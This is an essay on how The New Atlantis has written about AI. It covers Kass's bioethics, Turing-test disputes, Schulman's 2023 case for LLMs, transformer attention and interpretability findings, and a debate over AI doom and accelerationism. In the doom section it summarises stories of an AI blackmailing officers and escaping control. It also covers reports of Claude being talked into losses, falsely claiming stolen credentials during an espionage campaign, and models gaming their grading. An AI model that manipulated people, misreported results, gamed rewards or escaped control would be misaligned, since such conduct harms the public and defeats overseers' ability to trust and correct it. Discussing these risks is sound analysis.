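# The New Atlantis on Large Language Models and Generative AI Since 2022

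## The journal and its view of technology before ChatGPT, 2003–2022

The New Atlantis is an American quarterly that publishes long essays for general readers on the ethics and politics of science and technology. Its subjects have ranged from embryo research to missions to Mars, and AI has been prominent among them since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can produce and answer ordinary language. The journal's authors have since argued about whether such programs understand anything and which uses of them people should refuse. They have also argued about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and about existential risk, a danger that could kill humanity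 or permanently destroy its prospects. The journal has no single position on these questions, but its authors write in a tradition that formed around biotechnology two decades before ChatGPT, and many of their questions come from that tradition.

### Founders and editors

The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington, founded The New Atlantis in 2003, and the Center for the Study of Technology and Society publishes it. The name comes from Francis Bacon's 1627 fable about an island society with advanced science. According to the editors' note on the journal's 2020 masthead, Bacon wanted to promote technology and to foresee the moral and political trouble it would bring.

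Eric Cohen was editor in the journal's first year, when his *Bioethics in Wartime* (2003) defended spending time on embryos and cloning while American troops were fighting abroad. He still held the post in spring 2006, when his *A Note to Our Readers* opened a letters section. Adam Keiper, a cofounder, edited the journal for the decade up to 2017; the masthead of The New Atlantis (2011) lists him as editor and Ari Schulman as one of three senior editors. Schulman has been editor since September 2017, when the journal announced his appointment in *A Note to Our Readers* (2017). He has degrees in computer science and English, and the Gibbons Institute's *Ari Schulman* page lists an earlier job as an "ontological engineer" at Cycorp. The company made one of the longest attempts to give a computer common sense, a problem discussed in the AI essays Schulman edits, by supplying it with a vast stock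 of facts and rules for drawing inferences from them.

In *Who Is The New Atlantis For?* (2023), Schulman recalled that the columnist William Safire had praised the first issue in a letter but warned the editors not to let their "anti-Promethean mindset" confine them to one point of view. Schulman thought they had heeded the advice. The journal publishes agrarian critics of industry as well as Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who regards industrialisation as a great good. Schulman called these two temperaments "conservers" and "builders", and thought the journal had consistently been suspicious of utopias, including those of people who dislike technology.

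### Leon Kass and the question that comes before safety

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who taught at the University of Chicago, shaped the journal's way of arguing more than anyone else. He chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President George W. Bush and became the model for an AI ethics council in 2026. He wrote *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a working paper on human enhancement, for the council's January meeting that year. *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), which he published in the journal's first issue, began as a lecture on the same theme.

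Kass began there with the usual objections to drugs and implants that improve healthy people, and found each incomplete. Such products may be unsafe, but people would feel uneasy about them even if they were safe. They may give some people an unfair advantage, but if the products are bad, equal access does not solve the problem. Kass compared that complaint to a diner asking, "The food is contaminated, but why are my portions so small?" People may also be pressured into using them, as when parents medicate a child because the rest of the class takes the drug. Kass took this last worry more seriously, though it does not apply to adults who choose freely.

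Kass himself asked how a product affects its user's character and dealings with others. He argued that a child whom drugs keep quiet does not learn self-control, and that a declaration of love means less if a drug that mimics falling in love produced it. When people practise or study, the result is theirs because they can see how their efforts led to it, whereas they cannot see that connection when they take a pill. Likewise, Kass wrote that doing sums on a calculator does not make him "a knower of arithmetic".

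Kass allowed exceptions. A drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand did not count as cheating, because the skill remains the surgeon's. He also separated interventions in the body from outside devices such as the telephone and the Internet, because people can, at least in principle, see what a device does to them and stop using it. A chatbot is an outside device. To use Kass's argument against chatbots, a critic must therefore rely on the calculator example and show that users stop doing, or never learn to do, something worth doing themselves.

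The council worked in the same order. Kass explained in a discussion for SAGE Crossroads that it started from old and mostly reasonable desires, such as those for better children or a longer life, and only then asked what it would mean to pursue them by new technical means. In winter 2004 the journal published a symposium on the council's report, which opened with Wilfred McClay's *Science and Self-Government*. The journal's statement of purpose, which Mars Hill Audio reprints, still reflects this approach. The editors want a debate that goes beyond privacy, rights and autonomy to dignity, the good life and what the generations owe one another.

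### The wisdom of repugnance

Kass made his best-known argument before the journal existed. He published it in *The New Republic* in 1997, after scientists in Britain had cloned a sheep, and a law review printed a version the next year. People called the prospect of human cloning "repugnant" or "grotesque", mostly without being able to say why. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) argued that this reaction deserved respect. In crucial cases, he wrote, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that reason cannot fully put into words. His examples included father-daughter incest, even with consent, and eating human flesh. Few people can fully explain their horror at these acts, and nobody considers the horror suspect for that reason. Kass concluded that widespread revulsion is evidence of a violation, and that the burden of argument falls on those who would dismiss it as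 timidity or superstition.

The standard objection is that people have felt the same revulsion at things that were harmless or just. Many white Americans once recoiled from interracial marriage, and disgust at homosexuality helped to sustain the law under which a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing in 1952. People who felt this disgust could not tell from the feeling alone whether it was wisdom or prejudice. Kass had conceded much of this, writing that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though not always for the better. *Repugnance, Outrage, and Other Moral Excuses*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, discussed the criticism that this concession defeats his whole case.

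That goes a little too far. Kass also argued that cloning would confuse a child's identity, turn procreation into manufacture and give parents despotic power over their children. Readers can weigh those reasons without sharing his disgust. But the concession does damage his rule about the burden of proof, which would once have required couples of different races to justify themselves to people who found them repellent. People can still use repugnance as a guide to where a wrong might lie. By 2003 Kass was more cautious, admitting in the journal's first issue that initial repugnances are "hard to translate into sound moral arguments".

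### The case against thinking machines

The first issue of The New Atlantis (2003) carried an essay on artificial intelligence by the political theorist Charles Rubin, listed on the contents page as "on the project to make human beings extinct". Rubin criticized transhumanism, the movement to use technology to carry people beyond their biological limits. In 2006 he replied to the journalist Joel Garreau, who had challenged critics of such plans to offer an attractive future of their own. Rubin argued that even Garreau's optimistic scenario would change human life fundamentally, and that valuing ordinary life requires no grand project. Rubin, Schulman and Keiper later continued this criticism in a blog called Futurisms. *The Future of Human Nature*, published in First Things, recommended the blog for its coverage of nanotechnology, AI and the "Singularity", the supposed moment when machine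 intelligence escapes human control.

On the separate question of whether a machine could think at all, the journal's authors drew on two older critics. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the program ELIZA in the 1960s. In its most famous form, it imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's own words into questions. People confided in it, which alarmed Weizenbaum, and he came to argue that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can perform them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people understand a remark or a situation against an unstated background of bodily skill, habit and shared context, and that programmers could not write this background down as facts and rules.

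Weizenbaum's trick features prominently in Mark Halpern's *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (2006). In 1950, Turing had proposed that if a questioner exchanging typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person could not tell them apart, there would be no good reason to deny that the machine was thinking. Halpern credited him with one real insight, that the sign of thought is "not giving correct answers, but responsive ones". A responsive answer addresses the idea in a question and adds something the questioner did not supply.

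Halpern tested the idea on the transcripts of a contest that the businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored in 1991. Ten judges conversed with eight terminals, six run by computers and two by people, and each terminal had fourteen minutes to pass as human. When a judge asked one of the people, Cynthia Clay, whether she was familiar with *Hamlet*, she used none of the question's key words in her answer, which described a college kid who comes home to find his mother married to his father's murderer. Three judges still took her for a machine, some of them because she knew too much about Shakespeare. The winning program, which relied mainly on Weizenbaum's method, convinced five judges that it was human. When it repeated one man's typing error, he assumed it was teasing him.

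These results reflect worse on the judges than on machines. In the letters section that Cohen had just opened, Loebner complained that Halpern had picked the worst year. He wrote that the 1991 rules limited each terminal to one topic, and that the judges did not compare one person directly with one program, as Turing had described, until 2004. Halpern replied that better contests would not help, because the test itself was flawed.

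Halpern's reason was that good answers can come from something that does no thinking. The philosopher John Searle had made the point with a man in a locked room who answers questions in Chinese by looking up the characters in a book, without understanding any of them. Halpern preferred a plainer example, in which one man secretly owns the only table of sines in existence. The man can sell instant answers and pass for a great mathematician while knowing no mathematics, because the people who made the table did the thinking long ago. Halpern thought computers likewise deliver the "pickled or flash-frozen product of thinking".

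The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within weeks in *Alan Turing, moralist*. He pointed out that one could equally call the human brain a preserved fragment of its evolutionary past, yet nobody concludes that people do not think. He also argued that each of us infers the minds of others from what they do, and that a machine deserves the same treatment. Halpern had denied in his essay that we make this inference, saying that we accept any human being as a thinker on sight. Aaronson admitted that any argument he had for judging by behaviour was ultimately circular. Neither could persuade the other, because they disagreed about what would count as evidence.

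Halpern wrote that no computer had come anywhere near responsive, original conversation, but LLMs now hold it routinely, on *Hamlet* or almost anything else. His sine table analogy also fits them badly, since they compose replies to questions that nobody answered in advance. Halpern did allow for such progress, saying that a machine might pass the Turing test tomorrow and still prove nothing. But this is hard to reconcile with his praise of Turing, because if responsiveness is the mark of thought, a machine's responsiveness should be at least some evidence that it thinks.

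William Hasselberger's *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (2021) came closer to Dreyfus's objection. It reviewed a book by the computer scientist Erik Larson, who argued that AI could manage deduction (applying rules) and induction (generalising from data) but not abduction (leaping to a hypothesis that explains a puzzling fact). Hasselberger agreed with much of this but thought Larson still made intelligence too much a matter of logic. His example was the coffee mug beside his laptop. He knows endless things about it, including that it would be a poor birthday present for his wife and played no part in the French Revolution. But when wind from the window lifts his papers, all that matters is that the mug will hold them down. On this account, common sense is mainly the ability to tell what matters in a situation, and knowing more facts would not provide that ability.

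He borrowed another example from the philosopher John Haugeland: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Readers know at once that "it" means the raincoat, not the tub. Hasselberger wrote that this was a real problem for AI, and specialists shared his general view. As late as spring 2022, the computer scientist Yejin Choi, in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, called AI "narrow and brittle" because it lacked common sense. Current LLMs handle the raincoat sentence easily and can explain why a mug makes a good paperweight.

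Hasselberger also made a deeper claim, which such successes do not settle. He argued that following *Othello* requires a grasp of love, jealousy and betrayal, which people understand partly because such things can happen to them. He quoted Haugeland again: "The trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." If understanding requires having a life that can go well or badly, then talking fluently about Othello's grief does not prove that a machine understands it. But it is hard to say what a machine without such a stake would be unable to do. Hasselberger expected the lack to show in conversation, which he considered the hardest test for AI, but LLMs soon improved most in conversation. Schulman broke with this scepticism in 2023.

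Hasselberger was more troubled by the authority that people were already giving to limited programs in courtrooms, hospitals and workplaces than by any coming superintelligence. He feared that people would lose knowledge and control of their own affairs as they let software act for them, and he wanted them to decide which parts of life to manage themselves. Paul Dicken discussed one workplace use, AI in personnel departments, in a review that the journal's *Mind & Human Nature* page lists under spring 2022.

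## Whether chatbots understand, 2023–2024

The New Atlantis responded to ChatGPT with a symposium of eight essays in its Summer 2023 issue, "They're Here… The AI Moment Has Arrived". The subjects included pointless jobs, predictions of AI apocalypse and, in *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, the power of OpenAI's chief executive. In *The Speech of the Dead*, Walden (2023) defended the intuition that what people said in life should stay final after they die. Ari Schulman, the editor, wrote the lead essay, *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* (2023), subtitled "This time, believe the hype."

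Schulman argued that the transformer had neither of the faults that, in his view, had made AI disappointing to close observers since the 1950s. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 as a design for neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, and ChatGPT and its rivals run on it. Some earlier programs, such as Weizenbaum's ELIZA, had no real ability behind the performance. Others, such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had real ability, but it was narrow and took a great deal of human labour to build. Schulman's own experience had also given him reason to doubt the hype. As a computer science student in Texas in the 2000s, he used a neural network to match textbook titles to Amazon listings. It mostly worked, but each time he adjusted it to remove one set of false matches, he created three more.

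### Schulman's seven reasons

Four of his seven reasons concern what the new programs can do. They handle many kinds of task, use ordinary language, follow context, and respond to what a person has actually said. Two more concern how flexible their grasp of the world seems and how easily they acquire it. The last concerns their mistakes.

As evidence of breadth, Schulman cited the exam results of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, which scored in the 80th or 90th percentile on nearly every major standardised test. But a model's training data may include exam questions, which can inflate its scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reported signs that 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, had leaked into training data. When the researchers reworded questions, six models' scores fell by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost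 20 in law and ethics. Schulman's exam evidence should therefore carry less weight, though a model that had only memorised the wording would probably have lost far more.

For language and context, he used a question that earlier search engines could not answer, "How tall was the president when JFK was born?" Answering it requires finding the year John F. Kennedy was born (1917), the president that year (Woodrow Wilson), and Wilson's height. Google usually returned 49 feet. It looked for the most likely association between "tall", "JFK" and "born", and found the elevation of Brookline, Massachusetts, where Kennedy was born.

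Cyc, the system on which Schulman had once worked, gave the correct answer, 5 feet 11 inches. Its engineers had entered general propositions, such as that every presidency has a beginning and an end, and facts about particular presidents. Cyc reasoned from these and could display every step. But the company said the library had taken 2,000 person-years of work, and users had to translate their questions into Cyc's logical notation. ChatGPT, which had no such library, took the question in plain English, interpreted "president" as the president of the United States, and answered correctly.

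Schulman then discussed the sentence about a raincoat left in the bathtub "because it was still wet", which Hasselberger had called a real problem for AI two years earlier. A listener who takes "it" to mean the raincoat relies on the unstated assumptions that a wet raincoat needs special drying but a wet bathtub doesn't, that a bathtub is a good place to dry a raincoat, and that people who say where they left something are usually talking about the thing, not the place.

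Hardly anyone has ever put these points into words. Schulman called them elements of a person's posture, an unstated stance toward the world that lets people understand a remark without spelling out its background. He thought it misleading to picture them as entries in a mental library. The idea comes from Dreyfus, who drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein. We could give endless reasons for believing that the world did not begin five minutes ago, but nobody walks around with the sentence "The world is more than five minutes old" in mind. We just act as though the world has been here for some time. Dreyfus had doubted that computers could acquire such a background, but ChatGPT typically got the raincoat right although nobody had entered any facts about bathtubs. Schulman wrote that it displayed what "we would ordinarily deem a posture", which, if correct, was a first in the history of AI.

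On responsiveness, he quoted Halpern's 2006 verdict that no computer had come anywhere near real thinking, and asked whether it still held. He conceded that ChatGPT contradicted itself and invented bibliographies, and that Cyc remained better where reliable reasoning mattered most. But he was more impressed that ChatGPT could make unstated context explicit and try to correct itself when a user pointed out a mistake, and he concluded that "it can account for itself."

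His evidence that learning takes little computing power is the weakest part of the essay. The New York Times had trained small language models on a laptop in a few hours, one on *Star Trek* scripts and another on Jane Austen, and Schulman judged the results roughly comparable to ChatGPT's. He did not show that these models could handle the JFK question or the raincoat example, which is much harder than imitating Austen's style. His reading of errors is also open to doubt. Image generators in 2023 drew people with too many teeth or fingers, and Schulman thought these looked like the mistakes of "a highly foreign intelligence" working out how parts fit into a whole. They could equally be the mistakes of a program that had learned how hands usually look without learning that they have five fingers.

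Despite all this, Schulman denied that transformers are conscious, and therefore that they are "intelligent in the full sense of the word". He wrote that people who saw consciousness in ChatGPT were deceived, and that Weizenbaum had learned from ELIZA how easily this happens. Schulman offered no further argument. That ELIZA's users saw a mind where there was none does not show that a far more capable program lacks one. The denial also makes his use of the word "posture" harder to justify. For Dreyfus, the background belonged to people with bodies and habits, whereas Schulman applied the word to something that might be only "a persuasive imitation". His claim is therefore best taken as one about what the programs can do, which people can test.

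### How a transformer uses context

Some observers called ChatGPT "glorified autocomplete". Schulman rejected the label, but he got the technology wrong in two places. He wrote that older text-completion software predicts the next character or few, adds them to the text and starts again, and he implied that transformers work differently. Transformers use the same loop. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the design, describes a model that produces its output "one element at a time", each depending on the ones before, and names less sequential generation as a goal for later research. ChatGPT and its main rivals still write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

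What changed was how the model uses the earlier text when it makes each prediction. The recurrent networks that came before read a passage word by word and carried forward a running summary, so information about an early word had to survive many steps to affect a late one. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier token through an operation called attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the other tokens, which gives a score for how relevant each of them is. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and then adds the values together in those proportions. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

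Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, dₖ is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. The network learns to produce useful queries, keys and values by training on text, without anyone specifying which words are relevant to which.

The 2017 model ran eight of these operations side by side in each attention layer. Vaswani and colleagues found two that apparently linked the word "its" to what it referred to, the kind of link the raincoat sentence requires. In a program like ChatGPT, each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so the network cannot use "wet" when it processes "it". The network has to connect the wetness to the raincoat at later tokens, including those of the model's reply.

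The other mistake concerns word order. Schulman wrote that the model "must directly learn and predict" a word's position, and considered this one of the key breakthroughs. The model does not predict positions. Attention alone does not account for word order, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, so it could not distinguish a raincoat in a bathtub from a bathtub in a raincoat. Designers therefore supply each token's position as an additional input, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts it. Recurrent networks had less need of this because they read the words in sequence. The real advance was attention, and position information makes up for the loss of sequential reading.

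Schulman's conclusion holds up better than his explanation of it. "Autocomplete" correctly describes the task, but not how a network performs it. To predict the words that follow the JFK question, a model must arrive at Wilson's height. It might have memorised the answer or worked it out from other facts, and in either case it would be predicting the next token.

### Evidence of understanding since 2023

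Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to see which it was (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They gave it a sentence with the same nested structure as the JFK question, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They then built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept such as Texas, and traced which features influenced which. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

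They checked this by interfering with the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not have changed its answer like this. However, the model also used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they presented their successes as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common they are.

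Their study of rhyme is even harder to reconcile with "glorified autocomplete", because they found that a program outputting one token at a time can still prepare for a word several tokens ahead. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model started the second line, and they influenced how it wrote that line. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

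*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a plain-language summary of the same research, includes a less flattering mathematical example, in which the model settled on the number that the calculation should reach and then found steps leading to it. Schulman's statement that ChatGPT "can account for itself" was therefore too generous, because a fluent account may not describe how the model got its answer.

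The Dallas experiment concerns reasoning from fact to fact, which Cyc could already do. Posture is harder to test, but someone with a steady tacit grasp of ordinary things should answer simple questions correctly even when the wording changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18 models with 544 prompts that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

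That drop is weaker evidence against Schulman's view than it may appear. Any score short of perfect falls when a model has to succeed several times in a row, and Kelly and colleagues had built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Errors in visual perception, which reveal little about a model's grasp of language, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. For example, several models failed a picture prompt that required them to count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them.

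On text alone, the best models now roughly match ordinary people. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions on everyday reasoning, including trick questions. Its makers have removed their claim that people outscored every model, although their human average of 83.7% came from only nine participants. The models still have odd gaps. In *BrainBench* (2026), eight models failed three of 100 commonsense questions on every run, but the researchers had not tested people on the questions. Schulman's judgement that the models cope with unstated context has held up well, and critics now have to search for exceptions.

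### "AI Is a Hall of Mirrors"

Unlike Schulman, who saw something foreign in AI, Meghan Houser saw people's own reflection. In *AI Is a Hall of Mirrors* (No. 76, Spring 2024), she called AI "a Cubist portrait of the things we have already said and made".

The essay starts from Altman's promise, made on the day ChatGPT appeared, of assistants that answer questions, then ones that carry out tasks, and eventually something that "goes off and discovers new knowledge for you". Houser thought the words "for you" hid a paradox that people already knew from social media. Everything online is for you, from the video feed to the advertisements, yet none of it is for you in particular, because the software predicts what you want from the behaviour of people who resemble you. Spotify plays lullabies to a parent who used them for a few weeks to get a child to sleep. Houser added that as more machines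 talk to us, other people will talk to us less.

Houser argued that chatbots make the problem worse, although they seem to solve it by answering each person's question in that person's terms. Somebody thought each page in a list of search results was worth publishing, and even a scam shows the reader what another person wanted people to believe. A chatbot blends such pages together and leaves out the people behind them. Houser called the result "knowledge without knowing", because nobody exercised judgement in composing the answer. The user's words also steer the chatbot. When Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, pressed the Bing chatbot about its identity and feelings, it ended up repeatedly declaring its love for him, which Houser took as an echo of his questions.

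Many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources, so readers who follow the links can find the people behind them. Houser's larger conclusions do not depend on that detail. Houser concluded that AI cannot make people feel heard, because nobody is there to hear them, and that it "can't show us something truly new because it's not built that way". Houser treated the desire for discovery and the desire for one another as two sides of the same desire. But a person can discover something without meeting anyone, so even if evidence refuted the claim about novelty, the claim that nobody is there to hear people might still hold.

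### Whether AI can produce something new

A proof that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 is evidence against the claim that the design of LLMs rules out real novelty. The proof, one of 372 mathematical results by AI released that day, was of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to find even an approximate answer slightly better than a standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked toward a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him that night. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", by way of "some crazy recursive construction". It used neither of the two codes she named as familiar, though she still thought a more natural code might work. She also called the proof "alien craziness", which is much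 closer to Schulman's foreign intelligence than to Houser's mirror.

The same release contained an answer to a question about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. Aaronson (2026) reported the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, whose title ironically uses a dismissive name for LLMs from 2021.

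Someone who defended Houser by replying that people had posed all these questions and were already making progress on them would be giving up the original claim. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes such progress by three computer scientists, who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of the Unique Games proof spread. But anyone making this reply concedes that AI can produce new answers and denies only that it can find new questions, and many human mathematicians have spent their careers on questions that somebody else asked.

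The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that models seldom come up with new ideas when they must choose their own direction. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, and that on research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars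 of computing.

Mathematics may suit the models better because software can easily check a finished formal proof, whereas a training experiment takes time and money and a research plan has no automatic check. In any case, Epoch's results describe a tendency of current models, which does not establish the built-in limit that Houser asserted.

### Whether it matters that nobody is there

Houser's complaint about missing minds still applies to the new proofs, as the Unique Games paper shows. Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a formal proof, had certified the result, but Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the others. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and she had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to gather the main claims about one component from all over the text.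 People had good reason to believe the theorem before anyone could explain why it was true, which comes close to "knowledge without knowing".

How much is lost depends on what a person wants from the exchange. Houser granted that chatbots are useful for help with a line of code, a cover letter or a blocked sink, and few people asking about a blocked sink want contact with another mind. A letter of condolence is different, because it matters to the recipient that somebody meant it. Kass objected to drug-induced declarations of love for the same reason.

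The complaint also assumes that a chatbot has no mind. Schulman asserted this, while Houser was more careful and wrote that "the jury is still out on what sentience is". If a model did have experiences, a conversation with it would be an encounter of some kind, though not with a human being. Test scores and proofs cannot settle whether it has them, since Schulman could accept all of them and still deny that the model has a mind. Houser suspected that people who build AI hope for such an encounter, and took their fixation on artificial general intelligence as a sign that they, too, are tired of simulations and want to meet something other than themselves.

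## AI doom, accelerationism and the race with China, 2023–2026

AI might become dangerous whether or not it understands anything. In 2023 prominent researchers and executives warned that AI much smarter than people could escape control and kill or permanently disempower humanity, a claim known as the AI doom argument. Schulman was impressed by ChatGPT but found it hard to imagine how machines could take over. Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), from the same symposium, criticizes people who tell stories of AI takeover for overrating raw intelligence and forgetting how hard it is to get other people to do anything.

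### Elkus on friction

Elkus began with a scenario from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, in which an AI with no body persuades, bribes and blackmails people in positions of trust until rogue officers are willing to fire nuclear weapons for it. In another story, from the online forum LessWrong, a company's profit-seeking model escapes, wins the cooperation of China and Iran, and sets Western governments against one another. In both, the AI cannot act on the physical world itself, so its power depends on manipulating people.

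The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word friction for the faulty reports, breakdowns and accidents that spoil plans in war. Elkus widened it to include all the resistance people meet when they act on the world, and thought other people were its greatest source. His main example was Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which Putin planned largely alone and in secret. He needed agents to gather intelligence, recruit collaborators and stir up unrest. But informants, spies and senior officers all had reason to pass on good news, and nobody around him had the power to contradict him. Putin already controlled a state and an army, which the AI in the stories must first acquire, and he still could not get accurate reports from his own side.

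Elkus's second example was the failure of American health agencies and universities to get much of the public to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, despite their enormous combined knowledge and computing power. Elkus accepted the common view that human irrationality was part of the explanation, but pointed out that a machine mastermind would have to deal with the same irrational people. It would also have to deal with cunning ones. Uber and Lyft drivers had already colluded to trigger price surges in the software that managed them, and much of the traffic that online advertisers pay for was fake. In the doom stories, only humans run into such trouble.

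Elkus conceded that none of this "decisively" refutes the prediction of a machine apocalypse. He called the stories bad science fiction and proposed a black comedy instead. In it, a would-be conqueror simulates its campaign, finds that hucksters cheat it and much of its data is bogus, and decides humanity isn't worth ruling.

The concession was necessary because a plan defeated by friction can still harm other people. Putin did not get the quick victory he wanted, but his invasion started a war that has killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of people. The mask example also fits the scenarios poorly, because health officials needed most of the public to comply, while a blackmailer needs only a few people in the right posts. Elkus observed that engineers cannot reliably make even mindless computers do what they intend, to show how hard it would be for anyone to control human beings. But the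 same observation supports the doom argument's premise that people will fail to control AI.

### Testing friction since 2023

Anthropic soon ran an experiment that resembled Elkus's comedy. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude managed a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, choosing stock, setting prices and answering customers' messages. The customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, talked it into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away and sold metal cubes below cost. When an employee questioned why it offered a staff discount when almost all its customers were staff, Claude said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. Newer models did better when the experiment continued, although reporters at The Wall Street Journal still persuaded one to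 cut all its prices to zero.

This supports Elkus on the narrow point that people exploit machines as readily as machines might exploit people. But Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, which makes it easy to talk into giving discounts. A model that pursued its own aim might be harder to exploit.

Research on persuasion suggests the opposite. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect on opinions by up to 51%, and the right instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

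Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people agreed with political statements, which is very different from getting an officer to betray his country. Still, their results weaken one of Elkus's reasons, that other people's minds are always partly unknowable, because the models needed little information about any particular person. A program that talks to millions of people can also be effective even if it fails with most of them.

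A larger change is that AI can now do a good deal without a human go-between. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. There was still friction, as only a few of the attacks succeeded and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. But these were mostly struggles with software, which models have since become much better at handling. Elkus based his case on the struggle with other people, and an AI that can break into a system directly has less need to persuade the person guarding it.

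Many people who fear an AI takeover no longer expect it to come from a lone mastermind. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia's report, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Elkus had described drivers and advertisers who learned to satisfy a machine's measurements while defeating their purpose, and Christiano expects machines to do the same to us. On this account, AI doesn't have to manipulate its way into power, because companies and governments willingly hand it work when it gets good results. Elkus's friction would then protect people only if they were reluctant to delegate, and so far they have not been. However,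 Christiano's three-year timeline is a forecast, and gaming a test is a much smaller feat than seizing control of a country.

### Effective accelerationism

Elkus thought the doomsayers were naive, but others thought they were doing harm. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (2024) is a sympathetic account of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology, including AI, developed faster and with fewer restraints. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022. Forbes later revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left a machine learning job at a large technology company and borrowed money to start his own company.

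The idea came out of late-night conversations on Twitter during the pandemic, among engineers who felt crushed by their employers' bureaucracy. Jezos said some of their colleagues had come to hate themselves because everyone told them they were bad. "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes," he recalled thinking. The movement's name mocks effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid close attention to the risks of AI. Supporters call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. They hold that people learn what a technology does by building it, and that an industry paralysed by fear will never produce much benefit. According to Asparouhova, the founders support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which one of them called "reliability engineering", but object to letting fear direct the whole enterprise.

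Asparouhova thought the caution of 2023 needed more explaining than the reaction to it. That March, more than a thousand people, many of them AI technologists, signed a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. She contrasted this with the pattern the scholar Carlota Perez found in earlier technologies such as railways and electricity, where inventors and investors pressed ahead, a bubble burst, and society then absorbed the invention. Programmers in the 1990s had fought for the right to export encryption code, whereas some technologists were now fretting "before any demonstrable harm has been done". She suggested several motives for the caution, including a wish to court regulators, a taste for turning social problems into mathematics, and the reassurance of feeling important while the rest of the industry slumped.

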